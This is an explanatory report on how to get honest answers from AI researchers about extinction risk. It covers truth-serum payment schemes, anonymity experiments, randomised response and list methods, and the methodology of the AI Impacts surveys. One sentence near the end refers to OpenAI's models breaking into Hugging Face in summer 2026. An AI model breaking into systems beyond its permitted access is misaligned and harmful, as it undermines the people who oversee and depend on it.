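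In the largest test of BTS, the announcement reduced lying. In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) recruited nearly 4,000 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker flipped a coin five times and reported the results, earning a cent for every head. Honest workers would report about 50 percent tails. The control group reported 43 percent, while workers who were told that an algorithm from MIT would detect truth telling, and that the top third of scorers would win 50 cents, reported 47 percent.

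BTS relies on people treating their own answer as evidence of what others will answer. But a worker can't infer from her own coin flip how anyone else's coin landed, so the formula gave an honest worker little reason to expect a bonus. The workers still became more honest, presumably because they believed the announcement. Frank and colleagues also had about 3,000 people report dice rolls and paid more for higher numbers. Some people saw their possible BTS scores beside each answer, and others only read the announcement. Both groups were more honest than a control group, and showing the scores did not significantly change the numbers people reported for individual dice.

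The best evidence for the formula itself comes from an experiment with only 27 people. Weaver and Prelec gave them their list of real and invented items without mentioning honesty or explaining the payments, and after each answer showed them how much it had earned. Participants claimed to recognise fewer invented items as they went on, and by the last quarter of the list they were claiming significantly fewer than the earlier control group had. So people can learn to be honest from BTS payments alone. However, these participants had 60 questions to learn from, and Weaver and Prelec had set the payments in advance using answers from people who had already been told that honesty paid. A researcher who answers a single question about human extinction gets no such practice, and showing her what her answer earned would also reveal something about her colleagues' answers.

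Experimenters can separate the effect of the announcement from the effect of the formula by explaining a simpler scheme in full. Lehmann describes a trial of *peer betting*, in which people in effect bet on how common an answer will be among the other participants. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) explained the rewards completely and never hinted that honesty was the best strategy. Participants guessed which of two boxes of marbles was the right one, and could do extra unpaid tasks to see marbles drawn from it. The peer-betting group did more of these tasks than people on flat pay, but fewer than people who bet on the true answer. In a second study, peer betting increased the number of people who admitted breaking safety guidance on infectious disease by 10 percent, but it also left participants less confident that they understood the survey. A very similar scheme had no effect on honesty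 in a separate experiment.

### Two preregistered tests

Philipp Schoenegger reported in 2021 that BTS changed people's answers to questions from experimental philosophy, a field that surveys ordinary people about philosophical problems, and so he recommended it to other researchers. In 2022, Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, tried to replicate the finding with the same seven questions, on subjects such as torture, free choice and the nature of truth. Their study was a registered report, and reviewers accepted its design before any of the data existed, according to Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Understanding the key ingredients of the Bayesian Truth Serum*.

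Under BTS, participants hear that honesty pays, can expect to earn more, and have to predict other people's answers. Schoenegger and Verheyen planned to divide 700 British participants among four groups to separate the effects of these changes. One group received a flat fee. A second had BTS, with the usual announcement. A third could win the same bonus without BTS. The last predicted other people's answers while giving their own, but could not win a bonus.

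They found no significant difference between the flat-fee group and the BTS group, which they took as evidence against an effect of the size they had looked for, though not against a smaller one. They also found weak evidence that the prediction task itself changes people's answers. If so, asking a researcher to estimate her colleagues' views may alter the view she reports as her own. The BTS group had both the announcement and the formula, so the experiment could not separate their effects, but it found no sign that the two together had any effect. Perhaps there was little dishonesty to remove, because few people have a reason to lie about determinism. Lehmann describes another study that found BTS made no difference to people's answers about their health, well-being and knowledge of languages.

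Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, chose questions that people might well lie about. In a second registered report, they asked 877 people how far they agreed with socially undesirable statements. One group received ordinary pay. The other two were paid under BTS, and one of these received its first bonuses halfway through, to show participants that the researchers could score honesty and would pay for it. People under BTS admitted to fewer undesirable views, the opposite of what Neville and Williams had predicted, and the early payment did not significantly help.

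The talk of an algorithm may have made people more guarded. Or the BTS groups may have been more accurate, because people who click through a survey without reading it will agree with some shameful statements by accident. Neville and Williams had no invented names or coins to test which explanation was right. They concluded that the result cast serious doubt on BTS. The result also weakens Lehmann's generalisation about the announcement, published two months earlier.

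### Players who learned to lie together

Peer prediction, which scores each person's answer against another person's, has done worse than no scheme at all in at least one experiment. Gao and colleagues (2014) had Mechanical Turk workers play a simple game many times. In each round, a player privately received one of two signals and then reported one of the two. The researchers did not explain the mathematics, but they showed players exactly how much each combination of reports would pay. As Lehmann recounts, the players soon learned to earn more by coordinating on false reports. A control group on flat pay was more honest, although it had no financial reason to be.

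Lehmann points out that this game was unusually easy to exploit. Players had many rounds in which to learn, and honesty took no work because they only had to repeat a signal. Flat pay might do less well if people had to study a hard question before answering. Still, if an organiser surveyed the same few hundred AI researchers every year and published the results, the researchers would have some of the same opportunities to learn which answers paid.

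In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, the BTS formula also favoured a false answer. Among participants who had been offered only the 10 cents an item, claiming to recognise an invented item scored 0.23 on average, and denying it scored 0.08. These participants didn't know about the scores, so they had not conspired to raise them. The false answer scored higher because exaggeration was more common than they had predicted.

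### Psychologists and their own research practices

Researchers who fear for their careers have more in common with the psychologists in a survey that Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published in 2012 than with workers who lie about coins. John and her colleagues emailed 5,964 psychologists at major American universities and asked which of ten questionable research practices they had ever engaged in, from leaving measurements out of a paper to falsifying data. The survey was anonymous and drew 2,155 responses, a rate of 36 percent. A third of the respondents gave up before the end, but their partial answers were still usable because the practices appeared in random order.

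Anonymity made it impossible to pay people according to their scores, so the researchers promised to give money to a charity of each respondent's choice. They told the control group only that they would make a donation. They told the BTS group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful the respondent was, and included a link to Prelec's original paper. They did use the formula to set the donations.

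| Practice | Admitted it, control group | Admitted it, BTS group |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Checking the results before deciding whether to collect more data | 55.9% | 58.0% |
| Not reporting all of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Stopping early because the desired result had appeared | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Rounding down a p value, such as .054 to .05 | 22.0% | 23.3% |
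| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Excluding data after seeing how this would affect the results | 38.2% | 43.4% |
| Claiming to have predicted an unexpected finding | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Claiming without good grounds that demographics made no difference | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Admissions were higher in the BTS group for nine of the ten practices, but mostly by a few percentage points. Only the differences for stopping data collection early and claiming to have predicted an unexpected result were statistically significant after a correction for testing ten practices at once. Admissions of falsifying data were nearly three times as common in the BTS group, but so rare in both groups that chance could explain the difference. The effect tended to be larger for practices that psychologists found harder to defend, as one would expect if shame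 was holding people back. This pattern was weaker when John and colleagues left out falsification.

John and colleagues also asked respondents what share of psychologists had engaged in each practice, and what share of those would admit it. If 2 percent of people admit to something, and respondents think only one offender in ten would admit it, the true figure could be 20 percent. John and colleagues got their most alarming figures by combining such calculations with the direct answers. They estimated that 9 percent of psychologists had falsified data, although only 1.7 percent of the BTS group had said so. The difference comes entirely from guesses about colleagues, which pluralistic ignorance could easily distort.

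In 2016, Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz argued that the survey's questions confused the number of psychologists who had ever done something with how often psychologists did it. When they asked German psychologists about both, they got far lower estimates of how common the practices were. John and colleagues had also seen signs of this. In a smaller survey of people at a conference, 64 percent of admissions were of having done something only once or twice. Some of the practices can also be innocent, such as leaving out a measure that shows the same thing as another one. So the fact that 94 percent of those who completed the BTS version admitted to at least one practice does not show that nearly all psychologists cheat.

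The comparison between the two groups still holds despite this criticism, because both answered the same ambiguous questions. Lehmann also reports that a later team repeated the study with similar results. Since everybody was anonymous, the difference suggests that anonymity alone had not made the control group completely candid. But the study does not show that the formula caused the difference. John and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate the effect of asking for honesty from the effect of rewarding it. Lehmann adds that BTS rewards honesty only when other respondents are honest, while the survey asked how many offenders would lie. He thinks the intimidation method worked on the psychologists much as it does on other people.

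The study also leaves out the 64 percent of psychologists who did not respond. Some of them may have had the most to hide, and a donation that depends on honest answers cannot reveal the views of people who don't take the survey.

A similar experiment on AI risk would be harder to interpret. John and colleagues assumed that higher admission rates were more accurate, which is reasonable because few psychologists would falsely confess to fraud. But AI researchers can have reasons to overstate or understate the risk. If BTS raised the average estimate from 5 percent to 8 percent, worried researchers might have become more candid, or unworried ones might have raised their answers because they guessed that the organiser considered high answers honest. The average could also stay the same even if many people became more honest, because upward and downward corrections could cancel out.

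### From small bonuses to careers

In the experiments where BTS overcame a temptation to lie, the temptation was small and the experimenters made sure that the reward for honesty was bigger. In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, a typical BTS participant would have earned an extra $4.17 by claiming to recognise every item, while an honest participant could expect $8.33 from the prize. In the coin experiment, a worker could gain at most five cents by lying.

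Suppose, as before, that an AI researcher expects to lose $1,000 by answering candidly. An organiser who rewarded the top-scoring third of respondents would need prizes of about $6,000 each to make honesty twice as valuable as lying, as Weaver and Prelec did. In a survey of 300 researchers, the prizes would total $600,000. Rewarding only the top third may also lead respondents to prefer an answer with a small chance of an excellent score to the answer with the best average score. Lehmann complains that most experiments have distorted the schemes in this way.

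AI researchers are also better equipped than most people to read Prelec's paper and notice that whether honesty is rewarded depends on how everyone else behaves. They might therefore find the announcement less persuasive than online workers did, although the psychologists had a link to the same paper and still admitted to slightly more. Many of the experiments also had participants who knew almost nothing about the subject. Lehmann notes at least six times in his review that people did barely better than random guessing, so no payment scheme could have elicited much knowledge from them.

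Lehmann does not yet recommend any of these schemes for practical use, and thinks they should be compared with simply asking people what they believe, which costs less and usually works fairly well. A scheme would have to do better than that in a randomised trial, preferably with experts or experienced forecasters. Weaver and Prelec were far more optimistic about BTS, but conceded that even large payments might not be enough when a question carries a stigma. They thought anonymity might work better for such questions, and recognised that it is hard to pay people for their answers while keeping them anonymous.

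## Experiments on anonymity and indirect questions

An experimenter can test whether privacy makes people more candid by promising it to a random half of the participants and comparing the two halves' answers. Braghieri (2024) did this in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* with 1,699 students at the University of California's Santa Barbara and San Diego campuses. The students rated their agreement, from 0 to 10, with statements on sensitive subjects, such as illegal immigration and reparations for slavery. Other students had already indicated which answers were more acceptable on campus. For comparison, participants also rated less sensitive statements, on subjects such as school uniforms and import tariffs.

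Braghieri told the private group that other students would see only the overall results, and that nobody, including the research team, would match their answers to their identities. He told the public group that about 200 other students would see their individual answers, and reminded them that the laboratory had their names. At San Diego, the screen also showed the student's own name. The threat of exposure was fairly mild, and in the first round the other students saw only participant numbers. The private group may not have felt completely safe either, because the laboratory also had their names.

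In the first round, with 320 students, public answers were 0.24 standard deviations closer to the acceptable end of the scale than private ones, according to Braghieri's 2021 draft of the paper. That is about half a point out of 10, or a quarter of the gap between the private views of liberal students and everyone else. Over all three rounds, the shift was only about 0.13 standard deviations, according to the appendix to the published version. Public and private answers to the less sensitive questions were almost the same.

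The effect was larger than average among students whose views were unpopular. In the first round, moderates and conservatives shifted much more than liberals, so the gap between the two groups was one and a half times as large in private as in public.

### What readers can recover from public answers

Distorted answers can still be informative. If every AI researcher halved their risk estimate in public, a reader who knew this could double the figures to recover the sincere estimates. But if only some researchers do this, a public estimate of 5 percent might come from a candid researcher who believes 5 percent or a cautious one who believes 10 percent. Information is also lost when researchers with different beliefs all give the same acceptable answer.

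To measure the loss, Braghieri tested how well the students' answers predicted other things about them. Before the survey, each student chose how much of a possible $100 prize to give to a charity. At San Diego, the charity campaigned for transgender women to be allowed in women's sports. Given one student who had offered money and one who had not, a prediction based on private answers about transgender athletes would pick the donor 83 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for public answers. For telling Democrats from other students, the figures were 82 and 75 percent. Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, a summary from Bocconi University, reports that Braghieri also used a broader measure of how much the answers revealed and found public statements 30 to 50 percent less informative than private ones.

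Ordinary readers do worse because they do not know how to correct for the distortion. Orlando reports that students tended to take their peers' public statements as authentic when nobody had drawn their attention to social pressure. Braghieri asked students to work out the private answers from the public ones, and those in his 2023 experiment overestimated the distortion. An earlier group, who had seen two worked examples, estimated the averages fairly well, but most did not realise that students' political views determined whose answers had shifted. *Inference from Biased Polls* (Brownback, Burke and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2023) reports a separate experiment in which people were sceptical of flattering claims but did not adjust their scepticism to the direction or size of the exaggeration. A reader who assumes that all AI researchers are holding back, or that all are exaggerating, risks the same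 mistake.

Braghieri's figures are a poor guide to how much AI researchers distort their views. The students he studied risked disapproval but not their salaries, and they largely agreed about which answers were acceptable.

### Anonymity and care

Anonymity also removes *accountability*, the expectation of having to justify one's judgments to others. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that accountability reduces some errors of judgment and worsens others. It helps most when people learn, before forming a judgment, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose opinion they don't know. People who know the audience's view tend to drift towards it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to look for reasons why they were right.

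Public statements about AI risk rarely meet the helpful conditions. A researcher usually knows what her employer or funder would like to hear, and she may have already given a figure on a podcast. *Do the Right Thing* illustrates the problem in an experiment with staff from several advertising agencies. In a simulated meeting about an advertisement, accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to over what was most accurate.

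An organiser could try to combine the benefits of anonymity and accountability by asking anonymous respondents to explain their reasons in writing to a panel of experts whose views they do not know. But in a small field, detailed reasons might reveal who wrote them.

### Randomised response

*Indirect questioning* also protects respondents, by ensuring that no single answer reveals what a person thinks. The statistician Stanley Warner introduced the first such method, *randomised response*, in 1965. In one common version, each respondent privately rolls a die before answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI has more than a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction this century. She answers yes if she rolls a 1, no if she rolls a 6, and truthfully if she rolls anything else.

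Suppose 600 researchers do this and 240 of them, or 40 percent, say yes. About 100 will have rolled a 1 and about 100 a 6. That leaves 140 sincere yeses among the 400 people who told the truth, so the organiser estimates that 35 percent of researchers think the risk is above 5 percent. In general:

True share = (share who said yes − 1/6) ÷ 4/6

This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 200 respondents, the 95 percent margin of error is about 10 points, compared with 6.6 points for a direct question. To match the direct question's precision, the organiser would need about 475 respondents, or 2.4 times as many.

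The protection is also incomplete. If 35 percent of researchers are worried, an employer who learns that an employee said yes should infer a 73 percent chance that she is worried. The organiser can protect her better by having two faces of the die force a yes and two force a no. That chance would then fall to 52 percent, but the margin of error with 200 respondents would grow to about 21 points.

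Some people do not follow the instructions. A researcher who rolls a 1 has to say yes even if she is unworried, and she may refuse because she doubts anyone will believe she said it only because of the die. If a tenth of respondents always said no, the estimate would fall from 35 percent to 29. Where worry is the respectable view, people might instead refuse to say no, and the estimate would be too high.

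### The crosswise model and list experiments

The *crosswise model*, which Yu, Tian and Tang proposed in 2008, does not need a die. The respondent considers two questions, such as the one about extinction and whether her mother's birthday is in January or February. She reports only whether her two answers are the same or different. About one mother in six was born in those months, so the arithmetic is the same as for the die. If 40 percent of respondents say "different", the true share of worried researchers is 35 percent. Neither answer looks incriminating, as a "yes" can, and the method works well online.

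In a *list experiment*, the organiser randomly divides respondents into two groups. One group sees a short list of harmless statements, such as "I reviewed a paper last month" and "I have worked in more than one country". The other sees the same list plus the sensitive statement. Respondents report only how many statements are true of them. If the average is 2.10 for the short list and 2.45 for the long one, the organiser estimates that the sensitive statement is true of 35 percent of people. A respondent who reports that every statement on the long list is true reveals that the sensitive one is true of her, so organisers choose harmless statements that are unlikely to all be true of the same person.

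List experiments are easy to answer but very imprecise, because people differ in how many of the harmless statements apply to them. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1, an experiment with 200 people has a margin of error of about 28 points. To match the 6.6-point margin of a direct question, the organiser would need about 3,500 people, more than the 2,778 who answered the AI Impacts survey.

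### Checking the methods against the truth

Survey researchers can rarely check answers to sensitive questions, but an election gives them an official total to compare against. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2015), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, asked people how they voted in a 2011 anti-abortion referendum in Mississippi. They tested direct questions, randomised response, list experiments and *endorsement experiments*, which measure whether people's opinions change when they hear that a person or group supports something. According to PoliSciData, a political science teaching site, the indirect methods all came closer to the official result than direct questions did. Randomised response and endorsement experiments were the most accurate.

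However, a method can get the total right while misclassifying many individuals, if its errors cancel out. Wolter and Diekmann (2021), in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, describe a study by Kuhn and Vivyan that compared respondents' answers about voting with their individual official records in New Zealand and London. List experiments did not reduce the number of non-voters who claimed to have voted, but they made more real voters look like non-voters. Because these new errors offset the false claims of voting, the turnout estimate was closer to the truth than the one from direct questions.

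Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, found a simple way to detect such errors without individual records. They asked 1,685 members of a German online panel whether they had ever received a donated organ or had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. Both are very rare in Germany. Among people asked directly, none reported a transplant and two reported the disease. The crosswise model's estimates were 8 and 5 percent. Its estimate of excessive drinking was also 12 percentage points higher than the one from direct questions, which earlier researchers would have interpreted as greater honesty.

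Wolter and Diekmann repeated the test with about 5,800 people in Germany and Switzerland, and the crosswise model produced estimates as high as 15 percent for things that had happened to practically nobody. They attributed the errors to respondents who rushed through the questionnaire and to unrelated questions that did not split respondents in the expected proportions. List experiments did better, with no significant error in five of six tests. But Wolter and Diekmann also cite a list experiment in which 12 percent of respondents appeared to have been invited to dinner by the prime minister of Singapore.

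Schnapp explains in *Sensitive Question Techniques and Careless Responding* that random answers pull crosswise estimates towards 50 percent. If a tenth of respondents answer at random, a view that nobody holds will appear to have 5 percent support. This is a serious problem for questions about extreme estimates. If 3 percent of AI researchers put the risk of extinction above 90 percent, the crosswise estimate would be nearly 8 percent with the same share of random answers.

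### How large the bias usually is

If people are fairly honest when asked directly, an indirect method adds noise for little benefit. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) compares the results of published and unpublished list experiments from 1984 to 2017 with those of direct questions. The difference, used as a measure of sensitivity bias, was typically less than 10 percentage points. People overstated their support for authoritarian governments and understated vote buying, but showed almost no sign of concealing prejudice.

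A bias of that size would matter in a survey of AI risk, but a small list experiment would be a poor way to remove it. Under the same assumptions as before, a list experiment with 200 respondents is more accurate than a direct question only if the direct question is biased by more than about 14 points. With 2,000 respondents, the threshold is about 4 points. Randomised response has the same threshold with only 200 respondents, provided that everyone follows the instructions. Blair and colleagues likewise concluded that even unbiased list experiments of typical size are far less accurate than direct questions.

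Their average may not apply to AI researchers. Blair and colleagues argue that a person gives a biased answer only when she has an audience in mind, thinks it could find out her answer, thinks she knows which answer it prefers, and expects to suffer for giving another. An engineer who has signed a strict contract with an AI company may meet all four conditions, while a tenured professor with no funding at stake may meet none.

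### When either answer can be embarrassing

Most tests of indirect questioning, like the survey of psychologists' research practices, rest on the assumption that more admissions mean more honesty. Höglinger and Diekmann point out that this assumption fails for subjects such as cannabis use, where some people may be ashamed of an answer that others are proud of. It fails for estimates of AI risk for the same reason.

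Suppose 1,000 researchers answer a direct question about whether they are worried about extinction. Half work at companies where worry is unwelcome, and half at non-profits where it is expected. In each group, half of the people whose view is unwelcome at their workplace lie about it.

| Workplace | Number of researchers | Worried | Said they were worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 500 | 200 | 100 |
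| Non-profits | 500 | 300 | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

Two hundred people have lied, but their lies cancel out, so the total is correct. A method that got everyone to answer honestly would also count 500 worried researchers, so someone who judged methods by whether they produced more admissions would conclude that it had made no difference. If the survey included twice as many people from the non-profits, this method would count fewer worried researchers than the direct question, and the same person would conclude that it was worse.

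Looking at each workplace separately would reveal the lies in this example. An honest method would raise the worried share from 20 to 40 percent at the companies and lower it from 80 to 60 percent at the non-profits. But careless answers to a crosswise question also pull both figures towards 50 percent. If a tenth of people answered at random and the rest lied as much as before, the company figure would rise to 23 percent and the non-profit figure would fall to 77 percent. An organiser could easily mistake these changes for a small increase in honesty in both groups.

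*Controlling social desirability bias* describes a real survey with a similar problem. An extended version of the crosswise model produced a significantly higher estimate of Islamophobia on a campus there than a direct question did, but the researchers acknowledged that they could not tell whether the difference came from more honest answers or more false positives.

Braghieri's test measures how well answers predict behaviour, so it can be used without knowing which way people lie. Honest answers should predict a researcher's other choices better than dishonest ones, whether she had been overstating or understating her worry, and random answers should predict them worse.

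### An experiment with AI researchers

The experiments above recruited students, voters, advertising staff and members of online panels, but no AI researchers. An organiser could combine the experiments' methods to test AI researchers, recruiting from AI companies, safety non-profits and universities and analysing each kind of workplace separately.

Each participant would first decide how much of a possible $100 prize to give to a charity that tries to prevent AI catastrophes. An anonymous random code would link this decision to her later answers and let the winner collect the money. The organiser would then randomly assign her to one of three groups. The first would answer under their own names, knowing that other participants would see their answers. The second would answer anonymously, and the third would use randomised response.

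Everyone would say whether they thought the risk of extinction was above 5 percent. They would also answer a technical question that nobody finds embarrassing, to show whether the groups differed for reasons unrelated to sensitivity. To detect careless answers, they would be asked whether they had attended a conference that never took place. If social pressure matters, the anonymous answers about extinction should predict the donations better than the public ones do. This test is imperfect because a worried researcher may think the charity is useless or may need the money.

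The experiment would have to be large. If 25 percent of researchers said in public that they were worried and 35 percent said so in private, it would need about 330 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With randomised response, it would need about 570 per group. Detecting a shift in average answers as small as Braghieri's 0.13 standard deviations would require about 930 per group. Even the simplest comparison, between public and anonymous answers at three kinds of workplace, would take about 2,000 replies. At the AI Impacts survey's response rate of 14 percent, the organiser would have to invite about 14,000 people, and safety non-profits may not employ enough researchers to provide their share of the replies.

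People might also drop out when they learned that others would see their names. In Braghieri's first round, about 12 percent of students dropped out after he assigned them to a group, and the rate was similar in both groups. AI researchers have more to lose, so more of them might drop out of the public group, and the organiser would then be comparing different kinds of people. A much higher dropout rate in that group would be evidence of pressure, and the earlier donations would give some indication of whether mainly worried or unworried researchers had dropped out.

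## Anonymous surveys of AI researchers

The longest-running attempt to learn what AI researchers think about the technology's dangers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes the 2023 round. The survey team tried to contact everyone who had published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. They found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. They offered each participant $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes, and 2,778 people answered, a response rate of 15 percent.

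The survey by Grace and colleagues was confidential rather than anonymous. They told researchers that the results would be anonymised, but each person answered through a private link. They later looked up public information, such as region, citation count and type of employer, for samples of respondents and non-respondents. They then checked whether these details correlated with respondents' answers, which required knowing who had given which answer.

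### What AI Impacts asked and found

Each participant received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Everyone also divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, on the assumption that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people.

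| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The long-run outcome is extremely bad, "e.g. human extinction" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The mean answer to the first question was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was three times the median because a minority of respondents gave very high figures.

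The answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. But its median was twice as high, as also happened in 2022. The fourth question assumed that very powerful AI will exist and covered any extremely bad outcome, so it should have produced the highest estimates, but its mean was only 9 percent. Perhaps some respondents did not consider disempowerment extremely bad, or perhaps people are more careful about assigning probability to one outcome when they have to take it from another.

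AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It invited 19,874 researchers and received 2,052 replies, about 10 percent. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 replies. On the first question in the table, the median doubled to 10 percent and the mean rose to 18.3 percent.

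The doubling makes the change look bigger than it was. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when only a few respondents change their minds. Across the three extinction questions, about 47 percent of respondents answered at least 10 percent in 2023, and 51 percent did in 2024. That increase is small, though larger than chance would usually produce. Worry has not risen steadily, either. The mean answer to the question about long-run outcomes fell from 14 to 9 percent between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

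The answers from 2024 were about 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. They cannot show how researchers reacted to the events of summer 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

### Who answers and who does not

The average risk estimate in a survey depends heavily on who is asked. A survey of AI safety leaders in February 2026 found a median risk estimate of 25 percent among the 59 who agreed to publication. Before a public event at Harvard on AI and existential risk, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5 percent, on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the difference from the AI Impacts result to who chose to attend, although the question had also changed slightly and more than two years had passed.

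A few colleagues can stand out in a small survey. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI will cause extinction, or a comparable loss of control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the highest estimates, between 60 and 80 percent, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg. Others thought the risk was low, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to estimate it.

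AI Impacts invites everyone it can find from a fixed list of publications rather than hand-picking respondents. But most of them do not reply, and critics suspect that worried researchers are more likely to. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who leads the project, gives several reasons to doubt that this explains the results. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk. In 2023, 95 percent of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, and more would presumably have quit if questions about extinction put researchers off. Only about 10 percent said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among respondents who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median was still 5 percent.

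The last of these checks is the most convincing, because people who have barely thought about a danger are unlikely to take a survey to warn about it. The low dropout rate is weaker evidence, since somebody who disliked the questions could still earn $50 by finishing. Neither check can detect sceptics who read the questions and declined, as Thomas Dietterich did.

On the question about long-run outcomes, 58 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad one at 5 percent or more. Suppose some nonrespondents declined because they thought the whole subject was silly and would all have answered below 5 percent, while the rest would have answered as the respondents did. The median for everyone invited would then fall below 5 percent only if the first group made up more than about one in six nonrespondents. Based on a tiny informal poll, Grace thought around one in ten might have declined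 because of their opinions, though she considered even that unlikely. In 2024, AI Impacts let nonrespondents explain why they had declined. Twelve did, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including campaigns to slow AI down. That is also one in six, but twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to prove much.

The 5 percent median from 2023 probably holds. The 10 percent median from 2024 is much more fragile because only 51 percent of respondents gave at least that figure. On the same assumptions, it would drop if about 2 percent of nonrespondents were missing sceptics. An equally small number of missing worriers would make it slightly more secure.

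The comparison also found that people who worked in industry were only 61 percent as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. Women, people in Asia, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply. Some of these gaps may have lowered the risk estimates. AI Impacts found that people who had studied in Asia expected powerful AI sooner and gave higher median estimates of extinction or disempowerment than others.

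The shortage of industry researchers is the most troublesome of these gaps for studying sincerity, because industry researchers include the people with the most to lose by speaking freely. The shortage was probably worse in the 2024 round. Staff at the leading AI companies have been publishing less in the conferences and journals from which AI Impacts draws its list, so many of them would not have been invited. Surveys of company staff try to reach them directly.

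AI Impacts' methods still compare well with those of its main rival. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers, about 50 percent more than AI Impacts did in 2023, but only 4 percent of the people they contacted responded. Grace also complains that they chose whom to survey in a way outsiders cannot check, reported no attempt to measure nonresponse bias, and apparently excluded 20 percent of completed questionnaires. Her own next survey excluded 23 percent of replies, but for a stated reason.

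### Sponsors

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2023 survey. Both also fund work on reducing risks from AI, so critics have asked whether AI Impacts had a reason to find that researchers were worried. Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, which leaves little incentive to please any one funder. She adds that much of the money goes to respondents, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to bias the results.

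This is a reasonable answer to the accusation that AI Impacts slanted the results on purpose. Grace and colleagues also registered their analysis in advance and published the questions and anonymised data, so critics can check for slanting. But sponsors and organisers can influence a survey without dishonesty if they are more interested in extinction than in other subjects. Labour economists with the same budget would probably have asked different questions.

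Respondents may also try to guess what the organiser wants to hear. The invitations included some of the organisers' names and affiliations, so a researcher could look them up and discover their interest in AI safety. In 2022, Grace tried out different logos and affiliations, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its alarm about AI. She noticed no systematic difference in response rates, but she admits that this was not a careful experiment, and it did not test whether the answers changed. An organiser could test that by sending the same questions from MIRI and from a university robotics department and comparing the answers.

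### Wording

Small changes in wording can shift researchers' answers a great deal. In 2023, the combined forecast gave machines a 50 percent chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked about every *occupation* instead, the date was 2116. They could not explain the 69-year gap, since a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The gap was still 56 years in the 2024 round. Switching between asking for years and asking for probabilities had a smaller but still large effect. Respondents who were given a probability and asked for the year put a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while those given a year and asked for the probability put it 34 years away.

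Answers to the extinction questions were steadier, with medians of 5 or 10 percent on every version, and Grace treats this as evidence that the finding is robust. But every version asked for a percentage. In a study by Karger and colleagues, ordinary college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that this explains her results. She argues that a person who means one in a million would type 0 or 1, not 5. She also points out that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. Both are good points, but AI Impacts could settle the question by giving some of its respondents the lightning example.

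It is also unclear which catastrophe respondents have in mind. Grace and colleagues included disempowerment because they were interested in anything that would effectively end humanity's story, even if some people survived. Grace concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability, since some respondents wrote in other disasters. People often drop this distinction when they repeat the results. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI described the median researcher's view as something like "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", although the survey question also covered disempowerment.

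### Top worries and probabilities

When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers an open question about what worried them most, only about 3 percent named existential risk. This is consistent with the AI Impacts surveys, which asked for the probability of extinction, because a researcher can think extinction is possible and still worry more about something else.

Suppose 100 researchers all think that AI is certain to spread misinformation and has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction. If they all name misinformation as their top worry because it is already happening, none will name extinction, even though their median estimate of its probability is 10 percent. Conversely, a researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent may name it as her top worry because nothing else would be as bad.

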